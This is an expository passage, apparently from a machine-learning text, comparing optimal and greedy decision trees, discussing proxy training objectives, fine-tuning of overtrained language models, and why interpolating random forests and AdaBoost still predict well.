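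In 2024, Marton and colleagues also found optimal trees less accurate. They were introducing a way to train trees by gradient descent, which improves a model through many small adjustments, and in their comparison the exact solver DL8.5 came second to last. Van der Linden and colleagues point out that Marton and colleagues tuned every method except DL8.5, which they fixed at depth four, while the other methods typically grew trees to a depth of seven to ten.

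### Equal depth or free growth?

The loan example shows how the depth limit can determine which method predicts better. Suppose the narrow income bands are real. With two levels of splits for both methods, the optimal tree predicts better. If only the greedy tree is allowed a third level, greedy building finds the six-leaf tree, which is never wrong. A study would therefore favour exact search if it set the same limit for both methods, but CART if it limited only the exact solver.

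In an early study of real data, Nijssen and Fromont (2007) compared DL8, one of the first exact solvers, with J48, the version of C4.5 mentioned earlier. With the same simplified features and the same minimum number of cases per leaf, DL8 was significantly more accurate on nine of 20 data sets and less accurate on one. But when they let J48 use the original numeric features and smaller leaves, it was more accurate than DL8 on most of the data sets.

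Van der Linden and colleagues reviewed all the comparisons they could find and saw the same division. Researchers who propose an exact solver usually want the best tree of a given size, so they give CART the same size limit. Those who propose another kind of method usually want the most accurate tree of any size, so they don't limit CART's size. Both questions are reasonable, and their answers don't contradict each other.

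### A comparison on 109 data sets

Van der Linden and colleagues then examined both questions on the same data, in a study first posted in 2024 and revised in 2026. They used 109 public data sets with two classes, between 250 and 100,000 cases, and at most 50 features. CART and the exact solver received the same yes/no features, so any difference in accuracy had to come from how they built the trees. The researchers also tuned tree size within the training data, by choosing the number of splits for the optimal trees and, for CART, the penalty per leaf, from up to 30 values.

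With the same depth limit, the optimal trees were more accurate on test data than the greedy ones, by an average of 1.3 points at depth three, 1.6 at depth four and 1.7 at depth five. Because a few large differences can dominate an average, van der Linden and colleagues also ranked the methods on each data set. At all three depths, the average ranks differed by more than chance would explain.

Without a depth limit, CART had the highest average accuracy. It was only slightly ahead of the optimal trees of depth five, and its trees were about five times as large. This agrees with Bertsimas and Dunn's 2017 results.

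Any single depth limit is somewhat arbitrary, so the study also compared the methods across a range of sizes. Let $a_i$ be the highest test accuracy that a method achieves with at most $i$ leaves. The score is the average error over all limits from one leaf to sixteen:

$$\frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}(1-a_i).$$

The optimal trees had significantly lower scores than CART. Using the test cases to pick the best tree at each limit makes the errors look too low, but for both methods. In the three data sets that van der Linden and colleagues plot in detail, exact search has the greatest advantage for small trees. The advantage disappears as the limit rises, because both methods reach an accuracy that more leaves don't improve.

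The gains are also uneven. Van der Linden and colleagues repeated the comparison with balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy within each of the two classes. At depth five, the optimal trees were 0.9 points better on average, but CART had the better average rank. CART was a few points ahead on more of the data sets, while the optimal trees were far ahead on a few. So an average gain of one or two points doesn't mean a particular user should expect that gain.

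### Do optimal trees overfit more?

If Dietterich is right that a more thorough search overfits, optimal trees should do worst when data are scarce or noisy. Van der Linden and colleagues tested the effect of scarce data by drawing training sets of increasing size from three large data sets and limiting both the optimal trees and CART's to depth three. Without tuning, the optimal trees were less accurate than CART's on small training sets, as Dietterich's argument would suggest, but with tuning they were consistently more accurate. Tuning made less difference as the training sets grew.

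The noisy loan world shows why tuning helps. With two levels of splits, the optimal tree predicts worse than the greedy one because it fits more of the noise. But if tuning picks one split, both methods choose the cut at 40 and predict equally well. Allowing too many splits caused the harm, and exact search increased it.

To test the methods against a known answer, van der Linden and colleagues generated data from random trees of depth three, as Murthy and Salzberg had done. The standard setting had 1,000 training cases and three features, and they repeated each setting 1,000 times. With fewer than 1,000 cases, the tuned optimal trees were more accurate than CART with or without a depth limit. With more, the optimal trees and CART without a depth limit both reached 100% accuracy, but CART needed eleven leaves for a pattern that takes eight. CART with a depth limit levelled off at about 98%.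 Even when allowed four levels, it couldn't recover a tree of depth three.

This counts against Costa and Pedreira's 2023 suggestion that greedy and optimal trees become more alike as data accumulate. With more cases, a greedy program identifies the split with the highest immediate score more reliably, but that split can still be the wrong one. When van der Linden and colleagues added features, CART made more unnecessary splits and lost accuracy, while the optimal trees did not.

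To test the effect of label noise, they flipped up to half of the training labels. The optimal trees were more accurate than CART throughout. With a lot of noise, CART without a depth limit had the lowest accuracy and grew much larger trees, even though cross-validation had chosen its penalty. A rule that preferred higher penalties made these trees smaller, but reduced accuracy in experiments where CART hadn't been overfitting. Noise in the features gave similar results.

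These data suit exact search, because a small tree produced them. Van der Linden and colleagues therefore also used data in which the outcome depends on a weighted sum of the features, so that a slanted line separates the classes. A tree that splits on one feature at a time can only approximate such a line with steps. Suppose two features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the outcome is positive when the first is larger. A tree with $L$ leaves that follows the diagonal in equal steps misclassifies a share $1/(2L)$ of cases, which is 6.25% with eight leaves and 0.5% with a hundred. A tree of depth three has at most eight leaves, so a better search cannot bring its error down to 0.5%.

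On data of this kind with little noise, CART without a depth limit was more accurate than the optimal trees, though its trees were much larger. This advantage shrank as noise increased, because placing many small steps correctly requires reliable labels. At the same depth, the optimal trees were always more accurate.

Real data can resemble either case. On the three large data sets, CART without a limit kept improving as its training set grew, and its trees reached tens of thousands of nodes. In contrast, Oates and Jensen found in 1997 that trees kept growing after their accuracy had stopped improving. CART's continued improvement fits the theoretical result that the best tree size rises with the amount of data when the pattern is too complicated for a small tree. But the extra leaves can add little accuracy. On the electricity data set, with 10,000 training cases, an optimal tree with eight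 leaves was about as accurate as a CART tree with more than a hundred.

Some reports of overfitting in optimal trees rest on weaker evidence. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) compares a commercial program for optimal trees with a version of GOSDT that uses a model made up of 40 one-split trees to guide its search. On two data sets, the commercial program's trees seemed to overfit as they got larger, because their training accuracy rose while their test accuracy stayed the same. GOSDT's trees didn't show this pattern, possibly because the model that guided the search didn't overfit either. But the commercial program's larger trees predicted no worse than its smaller ones, so they didn't overfit by Riddle's definition.

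### What tuning changes

Choosing a size limit by cross-validation makes optimal trees a good deal more accurate, but the kind of limit hardly affects accuracy. Van der Linden and colleagues compared tuning the depth, the number of splits, the penalty per leaf, the minimum number of cases per leaf, and the amount of smoothing on the 109 data sets. They tried ten settings for each, with a maximum depth of five. All five methods gave about the same test accuracy, and all were better than no tuning.

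Smoothing adds $x$ imaginary cases of each class to every leaf before counting mistakes. With two classes, a leaf that holds $n$ cases and misclassifies $m$ of them counts as

$$\frac{n(m+x)}{n+2x}$$

mistakes. If $x=1$, a leaf with three cases and no mistakes counts as 0.6 mistakes. For a large leaf with no mistakes, the count is close to $x$. Smoothing therefore works much like a penalty per leaf, except that it charges less for leaves with mixed outcomes. This helps explain why the two gave similar results.

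The five methods did differ in tree size and running time. Tuning the depth or the minimum leaf size produced larger trees, because neither directly limits the number of leaves. Tuning the depth was by far the fastest method. Trying more settings generally made the trees smaller but no more accurate.

Tuning over an unsuitable range of settings can do as much harm as not tuning. Lin and colleagues, who introduced GOSDT in 2020, set the penalty per leaf to $1/L$ when they wanted trees with at most $L$ leaves. A perfect tree with $L$ leaves then has a penalized error (the error rate plus the penalties for all leaves) of $L \times 1/L = 1$. With two classes, a single leaf misclassifies at most half the cases, so its penalized error is at most $0.5 + 1/L$. This is below 1 for any $L$ above two, so a tree with no splits scores better than a perfect tree with $L$ leaves. Van der Linden and colleagues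 conclude that the setting is too conservative, since it rules out many trees with well under $L$ leaves.

CART's accuracy also depends on how its size is chosen. Without a depth limit, tuning its depth instead of its penalty made it significantly less accurate. The one-standard-error rule also lowered its accuracy in preliminary tests, as it had in Esposito and colleagues' study. Tuning CART badly can therefore make optimal trees look better than they are. Turning numeric features into yes/no questions at ten quantiles, however, made little difference to CART's accuracy.

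### Numeric features

An exact solver that can use only a short list of thresholds might lose some of its advantage. The ConTree solver of Brita and colleagues considers every threshold. On 16 data sets, its trees of depth three were on average 5 percentage points more accurate on test data than CART's and 0.7 points more accurate than optimal trees limited to a short list of thresholds.

An advantage of 5 points is much larger than the other studies found. When van der Linden and colleagues ran ConTree on 92 of their data sets, it beat CART by only 1.2 points at depth three and 1.4 at depth four, and these differences could be due to chance, according to the rank test. They left out the other 17 data sets because ConTree didn't finish within 24 hours. CART without a depth limit was again the most accurate.

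The choice of data sets probably explains most of the difference. *Breiman meets Bellman* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2025) gives the training accuracies of greedy and optimal trees of depth three on the same 16 data sets that Brita and colleagues used. The optimal trees lead by 5.0 points on average, but two-thirds of that lead comes from three data sets that have seven classes each. On one of these, which classifies image segments, the greedy tree has a training accuracy of 57.4% and the optimal tree 88.7%. A tree of depth three has at most eight leaves, so with seven classes it has little room for a wasted split. On the eight data sets with two classes, the average lead is only 2.1 points. These are training accuracies, but they suggest that the benefit of exact search depends heavily on how tight the size limit is for the task.

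### Slanted splits

Changing the kind of split can matter more than improving the search. *Optimal Hypersurface Decision Trees* (Xi He, 2025) presents an exact method for trees whose splits use a weighted sum of the features. In one experiment, the true tree had two slanted splits. Each method was trained on 100 cases, some mislabeled, and tested on new cases without noise. The table gives average test accuracies over 50 data sets.

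| Wrong training labels | CART, depth two | CART, four splits | Optimal tree, depth two | Optimal tree, two slanted splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 87.2% | 91.0% | 89.9% | 97.2% |
| 15% | 86.0% | 90.2% | 89.1% | 97.1% |
| 25% | 84.6% | 87.8% | 87.1% | 95.7% |

At depth two, ordinary optimal trees were about 2.5 to 3 points more accurate than greedy ones. A greedy tree with four splits and no depth limit was slightly more accurate than the optimal trees, but it had one more split than a tree of depth two can have. All of these trees were much less accurate than the slanted tree.

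With 25% of labels wrong, the true tree agreed with 75.0% of the training labels and the slanted tree with 76.4%. So the slanted tree had fitted some of the noise, but it still predicted 95.7% of new cases correctly. He takes this as evidence that optimal methods don't necessarily overfit. The test was favourable, though, because the method was given the right kind and number of splits, which an analyst wouldn't know in practice.

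The trees with slanted splits had higher test accuracy than ordinary optimal trees on 21 of 30 real data sets. But with more than a few features, the number of possible slanted splits becomes enormous, so for now this kind of exact search is practical only for very small trees.

### Between greedy and exact search

If exact search is slow and greedy search misses useful splits, a program could consider a few promising splits at each node and find the best tree that uses only those. Blanc and colleagues proposed a method of this kind in 2023, partly because they suspected that fully optimal trees tend to overfit. Their method keeps the splits with the highest immediate scores. Kohler and colleagues found that these are often nearly identical, with the same feature and slightly different thresholds. Their own method gets its candidates from CART:

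1. Run CART on the cases at a node and stop after a fixed number of splits.
2. Treat every split in the resulting tree as a candidate for the node, wherever it appears in that tree.
3. Divide the cases by each candidate in turn, and repeat the process in the new groups until the depth limit.
4. Use dynamic programming to choose the best combination of candidates.

CART's first split on the exclusive-or pattern is arbitrary, but its next one falls exactly where the outcome changes. The method can use that later split at the root, and splitting greedily from there completes a perfect tree of depth two. If the method takes only one split from CART at each node, it builds the ordinary greedy tree.

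On a data set about dried beans, the training accuracy of depth-three trees was 77.7% for CART, 84.1% for Blanc and colleagues' method, 85.3% for Kohler and colleagues' method and 87.1% for the optimal tree. CART evaluated 15 splits, the two intermediate methods about 17,000 and 26,000, and the exact solver that found the optimal tree about five million. On four of the 16 data sets, Kohler and colleagues' method matched the optimal tree's accuracy to three decimal places.

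Kohler and colleagues also measured test accuracy on a standard set of harder data sets, with trees of depth five or less and up to 100 random settings for tuning each method. On average, their trees were more accurate than those of CART and of STreeD, the exact solver that van der Linden and colleagues used in their main comparison. This doesn't establish that it is better to stop short of the optimum, because the experiment doesn't separate the effect of a less thorough search from the effects of tuning. STreeD also chooses from a limited list of thresholds on numeric data, so a method that can use others may fit the original data better. The thresholds can't explain the whole advantage, because Kohler and colleagues also report better results than optimal trees on data sets with only yes/no features.

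For deeper trees, the gain from searching more than CART does can be tiny. On a dataset of five million network connections, with a depth limit of ten, Kohler and colleagues' method had a test accuracy of 91.30% and CART had 91.29%. Their method took 340 seconds and CART took 25.

### How far the results reach

For problems with two classes and few features, there is good evidence that tuned optimal trees of depth three to five predict better on average than greedy trees with the same depth limit. The evidence also shows that optimal trees don't overfit more than greedy trees once their size is tuned. But they haven't been shown to predict better than greedy trees that can grow to any size, and CART without a depth limit has predicted slightly better on average.

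The limits on features and depth come mostly from computing time. Van der Linden and colleagues left out data sets with more than 50 features or more than eight numeric ones, so their results are weak evidence about data with hundreds of measurements per case. They expect similar results with more than two classes, and the seven-class data sets above support this, but they advise caution about slanted splits.

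The value of an optimal tree therefore depends on whether someone needs the tree to be small. A loan officer can check eight leaves by hand but not several hundred. If nobody has to read the model, a random forest, which averages many greedy trees, usually predicts better than a single tree of either kind. In Bertsimas and Dunn's tests, switching from CART to optimal trees closed only about a sixth of the gap between CART and random forests.

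## Should training optimise the measure the model is judged by?

CART and the exact solvers in these comparisons differ in what they optimise as well as in how thoroughly they search. The exact solvers minimise mistakes, while CART chooses each split by Gini impurity. Gini impurity is a proxy objective, a quantity that a program optimises in place of the measure people will use to judge the model.

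A model trained on a proxy can fall short in two ways. It may do worse on new cases than on the training cases, a gap that pruning and tuning address. It may also score well on the proxy but poorly on the real measure, even on the training data. A larger training set narrows the first gap but doesn't necessarily fix the second problem.

### Why greedy trees need a proxy

Suppose 100 loans reach a node, 80 of them repaid and 20 in default. A split sends 50 repaid loans to the left, and the other 30 repaid loans and all 20 defaults to the right. The node predicts repayment before the split and both leaves predict it afterwards, so there are 20 mistakes either way, and a greedy program that counted mistakes would measure no gain. Yet the split is useful, because all the defaults are now among 50 loans instead of 100, and one more split might separate them. CART uses the weighted Gini impurity,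 which falls from 32 to 24, so it counts the split as an improvement.

Let $q$ be the share of defaults among the $n$ cases at a node. A split sends a share $\tau$ of the cases to the right, and the shares of defaults on the left and right are $p$ and $r$, so $q = (1-\tau)p + \tau r$. If $G(q)$ is the score per case, the split lowers the total by

$$n\,\big[G(q) - (1-\tau)\,G(p) - \tau\,G(r)\big].$$

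For mistakes, $G(q) = \min(q, 1-q)$, which consists of two straight lines that meet at one half. The total falls only if $p$ and $r$ lie on opposite sides of one half, so that the two leaves predict different outcomes. For Gini impurity, $G(q) = 2q(1-q)$, which is strictly concave, so its value at an average of two different points is higher than the average of its values at those points. The reduction is $2n\tau(1-\tau)(r-p)^2$, which is positive whenever the two shares differ. In the example it is 2 × 100 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4² = 8.

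Kearns and Mansour (1996), in *On the Boosting Ability of Top-Down Decision Tree Learning Algorithms*, prove that greedy building with a suitable concave criterion can combine many weak splits into an accurate tree. They assume that, however we weight the cases, some available split predicts the outcome with an error of at most $1/2 - \gamma$. The proof applies this assumption after giving the two classes equal total weight. Without this weighting, always predicting repayment would count as a good split at an 80/20 node, although it separates nothing. With equal weights, using the example's split to predict default on the right gives an error of 18.75%, because it misclassifies 30 of the 80 repaid loans and none of the defaults.

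A split that beats chance in this sense must give its two sides different shares of defaults, so it produces a gain under any strictly concave criterion. Kearns and Mansour add up these gains to find how many splits are enough to bring the error below $\epsilon$. The constant $c$ differs between rows.

| Criterion | Number of splits that is enough |
|---|---|
| Gini impurity, used by CART | $2^{c/(\gamma^2\epsilon^2)}$ |
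| Entropy, used by C4.5 | $(1/\epsilon)^{c\log(1/\epsilon)/\gamma^2}$ |
| $2\sqrt{q(1-q)}$ | $(1/\epsilon)^{c/\gamma^2}$ |

Kearns and Mansour derived the last criterion from their analysis. It bends more sharply than the others when a leaf is nearly pure, so making such a leaf purer still improves it substantially. Halving the target error multiplies its bound on the number of splits by a fixed factor but raises the Gini bound to the fourth power. Kearns and Mansour also show that no method of building trees can guarantee a bound of a better form than this one. They don't show that Gini impurity needs as many splits as its bound allows.

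All three bounds are much too large to guide practice. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and a target error of 10%, the constant in the proof gives $10^{3200}$ splits even for the best criterion. The theorem is more useful for explaining why greedy building works when single splits carry some information. It doesn't cover the exclusive-or pattern, where no first split does better than chance.

### The best objective depends on the search

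An exact search evaluates later splits directly, so it doesn't need a criterion that registers their gains in advance. To see which objective suits it, van der Linden and colleagues trained greedy and optimal trees of depth four on their 109 data sets, tuning the size of both kinds. They compared the plain count of mistakes with six other objectives, including Gini impurity, entropy, a smoothed count of mistakes and a Bayesian score.

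The strictly concave objectives led to significantly higher test accuracy than the others for greedy trees, but significantly lower test accuracy for optimal trees. Differences within each group of objectives were not significant, so the smoothed count did about as well as the plain one.

A second possible split of the 100 loans shows how a concave objective can mislead an exact search.

| Split | Left leaf | Right leaf | Mistakes | Weighted Gini impurity |
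|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 repaid, 0 defaults | 30 repaid, 20 defaults | 20 | 24.0 |
| Second | 72 repaid, 10 defaults | 8 repaid, 10 defaults | 18 | 26.4 |

If the tree can have only one split, the second candidate split is better, since it makes fewer mistakes. An exact search that minimises Gini impurity picks the first, and would still do so with 100,000 loans in the same proportions. The first split has lower impurity because it produces a pure group and leaves the remaining loans for later splits to sort out, but a one-split tree has no later splits. If the tree can have two levels, an exact search that minimises mistakes will choose the first split whenever later splits make it worthwhile.

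So whether Gini impurity is a better objective than the number of mistakes depends on how the program searches. The same was true of precision in Janssen and Fürnkranz's experiments with rules. Even if an experiment with CART shows that a criterion is good for choosing the next split, the criterion may be bad for choosing a whole tree.

The result also suggests that optimal trees owe part of their advantage over CART to their objective. Better search matters too. Van der Linden and colleagues included optimal trees trained on two concave objectives in their comparison across size limits. Trees trained on one of these still did significantly better than CART, which used Gini impurity. The other, the Bayesian score, was the only objective in that comparison for which optimal trees did not significantly beat CART.

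Direct optimisation may help most where nobody has found a good proxy. A 2013 survey by Lomax and Vadera lists many splitting criteria for problems in which some mistakes are worse than others, and none is clearly the best. Kamiran and colleagues tried several criteria in 2010 to make trees fairer between groups, without significant improvement. An exact solver can directly minimise the total error, weighted by how bad each mistake is, or find the most accurate tree that meets a fairness condition.

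### Trees trained for F1 and the Matthews correlation

Accuracy can be the wrong measure when one outcome is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 card payments are fraudulent. A model that never flags a payment is 98% accurate. Another model flags 40 payments, catches 15 of the 20 frauds, and is 97% accurate. A bank would probably prefer the second.

Let $TP$ be the number of frauds the model flags, $FP$ the number of honest payments it flags, $FN$ the number of frauds it misses and $TN$ the number of honest payments it lets through. The F1 score is

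$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent) and recall (the share of frauds that the model flags). The second model has a precision of 37.5% and a recall of 75%, so its F1 is 0.5, while the first model's F1 is zero.

F1 ignores the honest payments that the model correctly lets through. The Matthews correlation coefficient includes them:

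$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP\cdot TN - FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}.$$

This is the ordinary correlation between predictions and outcomes when we code both as 0 or 1. It is 1 for perfect predictions and, by convention, 0 for a model that predicts the same outcome for everyone. The second fraud model scores 0.52.

Both measures are harder to optimise than accuracy because the leaves of a tree no longer contribute separately. Flagging a leaf as fraud raises F1 only if the leaf's share of fraud is more than half the tree's F1 without that flag. A leaf with 30% fraud should therefore be flagged if that F1 is 0.5, but not if it is 0.8. The usual dynamic programming adds the best scores from the two sides of a split, so it doesn't work here.

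In *Generalized Optimal Classification Trees*, Tu, Fan and Wu (2026) instead describe the whole tree to a general-purpose mixed-integer solver and make F1 one of the unknowns. The definition of F1 then involves a product of two unknowns, which makes the problem harder. They remove the product exactly by writing one of the two, a count of cases, in binary, which takes only 18 digits even with 100,000 cases. The same technique works for the Matthews correlation, with more extra variables.

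They trained trees of depth five on 18 data sets for each of three objectives. The table gives mean scores on test data.

| Training objective | Accuracy | F1 | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.808 | 0.717 | 0.551 |
| F1 | 0.805 | 0.760 | 0.554 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.811 | 0.753 | 0.575 |

On average, each measure was highest when training optimised it, except accuracy, which was highest when training optimised the Matthews correlation. Training for F1 instead of accuracy raised test F1 on ten data sets, lowered it on two and made no difference on six.

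But most of the average gain in F1 comes from one data set, about proteins in yeast. Without it, the average gain falls from 4.3 points to 1.7. On that data set, the tree trained for accuracy almost never predicted the rarer class and had an F1 of 0.085, compared with 0.563 for the tree trained for F1. On one of the heart disease data sets, training for F1 lowered test F1 from 0.826 to 0.745. The results also appear to come from a single test set for each data set, since the three accuracies on the heart data match 60, 55 and 59 correct predictions out of 68. A few patients can therefore change the ranking.

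Many of these trees may not be optimal. In 15-minute runs at this depth, the solver proved its tree optimal for F1 on only six of the 18 data sets. Training for the Matthews correlation gave accuracy 0.3 points higher than training for accuracy did, but an unfinished search or chance could explain the difference. The lead is too small to recommend training for the Matthews correlation when the goal is accuracy, though there is no sign in these results that doing so lowers accuracy.

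On a German credit data set, the tree trained for F1 had the highest F1 of the three, 0.851, but its Matthews correlation was exactly zero and its accuracy was 74.0%. A tree gets these scores when it predicts the larger class for every applicant, and that class makes up 74% of cases and counts as the positive one. Such a tree can't tell applicants apart, so F1 is a poor target when the positive class is the common one. A bank that knows what each kind of mistake costs would do better to minimise the expected cost.

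### The case for a Bayesian score

The strongest challenge to counting mistakes comes from Sullivan, Tiwari and Thrun (2023), in *MAPTree*, whose subtitle promises to beat "optimal" decision trees. Their method looks for the tree that is most probable given the data, under assumptions fixed in advance. It maximises

$$P(T)\prod_{\text{leaves}} \frac{B(c_1+\rho,\ c_0+\rho)}{B(\rho,\rho)},$$

where $P(T)$ is the tree's probability before seeing the outcomes, $c_1$ and $c_0$ are the numbers of cases of each class in a leaf, and $B$ is the beta function. The fraction is the probability of the leaf's recorded outcomes, averaged over all the default rates that the leaf might have. The constant $\rho$ sets how much weight moderate rates receive in that average.

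Before using the outcomes, the method gives a node at depth $d$ a probability of $0.95/\sqrt{1+d}$ of splitting. This is 95% at the root, 67% one level down and 48% at depth three. It then divides that probability equally among the available splits. The penalty for each split is therefore larger when there are more to choose from, much as the Bonferroni correction requires a higher score when there are more candidates. These probabilities set the penalty on tree size, so Sullivan and colleagues do no tuning.

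When we score the first split of the 100 loans with $\rho = 2.5$, the split makes the recorded outcomes about 34,000 times more probable, although it doesn't remove any mistakes. If there are 100 possible splits at the root, and both new leaves could still split further, the assumptions about tree shape reduce this factor to about 700, so the split still scores much higher than leaving the root unsplit.

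Sullivan and colleagues tested MAPTree on 16 data sets with ten-fold cross-validation and reported accuracy relative to CART trees of depth four. Against each competing method, MAPTree either predicted better or did about as well with smaller trees. They also generated data from 20 random trees with 40 yes/no features and flipped up to 25% of the training labels. Some methods matched MAPTree at a single noise level, but none matched it at every level.

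These results don't show that the Bayesian score is a better objective for exact search. MAPTree proved that it had found the most probable tree on only five of the 16 data sets. Van der Linden and colleagues also argue that the competing optimal trees were at a disadvantage because Sullivan and colleagues did not properly tune the size of those trees. Sullivan and colleagues did try several settings for the competing methods and found that the results depended heavily on the settings, which fits this explanation.

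In the later test on 109 data sets, the Bayesian leaf score was one of the concave objectives that made optimal trees less accurate. That test tuned the number of splits instead of using MAPTree's assumptions about tree shape. The result is therefore evidence against using the leaf score to maximise accuracy, but the complete method may still work well when tuning is impractical.

The Bayesian score is also easier to justify when people want probabilities. A lender who sets interest rates benefits from knowing that one group never defaulted and that 40% of another did, even if the model predicts repayment for both. If each leaf predicts its share of defaults, the sum of squared errors on the training data is half the weighted Gini impurity. In the example, this sum falls from 16 to 12. Gini impurity is then no longer a proxy, because minimising it also minimises the squared error of the probabilities.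 Sullivan and colleagues also compared methods by the probability each gave to the test outcomes, and a score based on probabilities is a natural choice for that comparison.

### When a better starting model gives a worse final one

The first stage of training a language model optimises something other than what users want. In this stage, called pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large collection of text. Developers then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples, for instance to make it follow instructions. They usually expect a better pretrained model to give a better fine-tuned one.

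Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, using saved versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, the model improved as pretraining went from 2.3 trillion to 3 trillion tokens. After instruction tuning, the 3-trillion-token version was up to 3% worse than the 2.3-trillion-token version on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and about 2% worse on ARC, a set of science questions. Overall, it performed about as well as a version pretrained on only 1.5 trillion tokens.

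The pretrained model also improved on separate tests, so this isn't overfitting to the pretraining text in the usual sense. A developer who chose between versions by those tests would pick the wrong one for instruction tuning. The best version also depends on what the developer wants the model to do. When Springer and colleagues fine-tuned the same versions to work with images, scores on image tasks kept improving with longer pretraining, but scores on some language tasks fell.

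"Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune" argues that longer pretraining can make a model worse after fine-tuning because its performance becomes more sensitive to changes in its parameters. In experiments with models of 15 to 90 million parameters, adding random noise of a fixed size to the parameters did more damage to models with longer pretraining. At first, pretraining improved the model faster than this damage grew, but later the damage grew faster, so the disturbed model got worse. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate, which controls the size of each update, showed the same pattern. Smaller updates reduced the damage but could also prevent the model from learning the new task well.

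The evidence from larger models is weaker. Springer and colleagues did not see the effect in OLMo-7B trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. The saved versions of OLMo-1B also came from a single training run in which the learning rate gradually fell, so later versions differed from earlier ones in learning rate as well as number of tokens. The small-model experiments avoided this problem by lowering the learning rate to zero at the end of every run.

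In a reply titled *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) attribute more of the damage to the falling learning rate. They measured how much a model's predictions change after a small random change to its parameters. In two models whose developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining, this sensitivity stayed flat during the constant phase and rose sharply once the rate fell. In one of them, SmolLM3-3B, the loss of abilities after fine-tuning jumped at the same point. If the number of tokens alone were responsible, the damage should have grown throughout the constant phase as well.

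Rofin and colleagues also fine-tuned four models of about a billion parameters at different learning rates and compared them when they fitted the fine-tuning data equally well. Models fine-tuned at lower rates had kept more of their earlier abilities, so models with the same score on the same training objective can still differ in what they can do. The researchers recommend the lowest fine-tuning rate that still gives good results on the new task, and they cite other 2026 work that reduces sensitivity by shortening or omitting the fall in the learning rate during pretraining. Most of their models have one to three billion parameters, and they acknowledge that the evidence linking the learning rate to sensitivity is correlational.

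## Why do some models that fit the training data perfectly still predict well?

A fully grown tree fits the noise in its training data, so it often predicts worse than a pruned one. But random forests and large neural networks often fit noisy data perfectly and still predict well. Statisticians call such a perfect fit interpolation.

### Random forests of fully grown trees

A random forest is a large collection of trees, often several hundred, that vote on each prediction. The program builds each tree as follows:

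1. Draw $n$ cases at random from the $n$ training cases, with replacement, so that some cases appear more than once and others not at all.
2. At each node, pick a few features at random and choose the best split on any of them.
3. Keep splitting until every leaf is pure, and don't prune.

The chance that a sample misses a particular case is $(1-1/n)^n$, which is close to $1/e$, or 37%, so each tree is trained on about 63% of the cases. Wyner, Olson and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers*, point out that the whole forest still very nearly always fits the training data perfectly. Every tree trained on a case gives it its recorded label, and those trees form a majority. With 500 trees, the chance that half or more of them were trained without a particular case is less than one in ten million.

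Voting helps because the trees make different mistakes. Suppose that each tree's prediction for a new case has variance $\sigma^2$, and that any two trees' predictions have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the average of $B$ trees is the mean of all $B^2$ covariances between them, of which $B$ equal $\sigma^2$ and the rest equal $\rho\sigma^2$. This gives

$$\rho\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{B}.$$

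Adding trees shrinks only the term divided by $B$. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, $\rho = 0.5$ and 500 trees, the variance of the average is 0.501, and more trees would hardly lower it. Choosing features at random makes the trees less alike. If this lowers the correlation to 0.2 but raises each tree's variance to 1.2, the variance of the average still falls to 0.242.

On the ten loans, however, a random forest predicts no better than the larger loan tree. Income is the only feature, so each fully grown tree gives an applicant the label of the borrower with the nearest income in that tree's sample. The nearest of all ten borrowers appears in about 65% of the samples, so with enough trees the majority vote gives the applicant that borrower's label. The forest therefore has the same income bands as the larger loan tree, and the same 32% error in the noisy world.

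With more features, the trees can isolate a mislabelled borrower in different ways. One tree may cut on either side of the borrower's income, and another on either side of the borrower's age. If no other mislabelled borrower is nearby, a new applicant gets the wrong prediction only when more than half of all the trees put the applicant in a leaf with the mislabelled borrower. Only 63% of the trees were trained on that borrower, so about four in five of those must put the applicant in the borrower's leaf. This usually happens only if the applicant resembles the borrower in most respects.

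### How far a noisy case spreads

Wyner and colleagues illustrate the same point with 20 training cases on a 20-by-20 grid, with exactly one case in each row and each column. New cases are positive 75% of the time wherever they fall, so the best model always predicts positive. Five of the training cases are negative.

One model that fits these cases perfectly predicts negative only in the five cells that hold a negative case, so it differs from the best prediction in 5 of the 400 cells, or 1.25% of the square. Another model that fits perfectly is simpler because it uses only one of the two features, but it has to predict negative in five whole columns, or 25% of the square. With $n$ cases and $d$ features, the first model differs from the best prediction in a share $0.25n/n^d$ of the space. With two or more features, this share approaches zero as $n$ grows, so a model that fits noisy data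 perfectly can come arbitrarily close to the best possible predictions.

To test whether real methods behave this way, Wyner and colleagues generated 400 cases with two features and made 80 of them, chosen at random, negative. They compared three methods that fitted all 400 cases perfectly. The nearest-neighbour method copies the label of the closest training case. AdaBoost builds trees one after another, giving more weight to cases that the previous tree got wrong, and takes a weighted vote. The error rates in the table follow from the earlier formula for wrong leaf labels, with 20% noise.

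| Method | Share of the square with the best prediction | Error on new cases |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 79% | 32.6% |
| AdaBoost, 100 rounds | 87% | 27.8% |
| Random forest, 500 trees | 94% | 23.6% |
| Best possible | 100% | 20.0% |

A tree pruned to a single leaf would have had the lowest possible error, because there was no pattern to learn. In another simulation, the likely outcome depended on whether a case fell inside a circle, and the lowest possible error was 10%. The random forest and AdaBoost were wrong on about 13% of cases, a pruned CART tree on 18% and nearest neighbour on 20%. The pruned tree had too few splits to approximate the circle well, while with nearest neighbour, each noisy case affected predictions over too large an area.

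AdaBoost also kept improving as it added trees. With 5,000 cases and 20 features, again with 20% noise and no pattern, its prediction differed from the best possible one for 14.3% of new cases after nine rounds but only 0.08% after 1,000. By the same formula, its error on new cases fell from 28.6% to just above 20%, the lowest possible.

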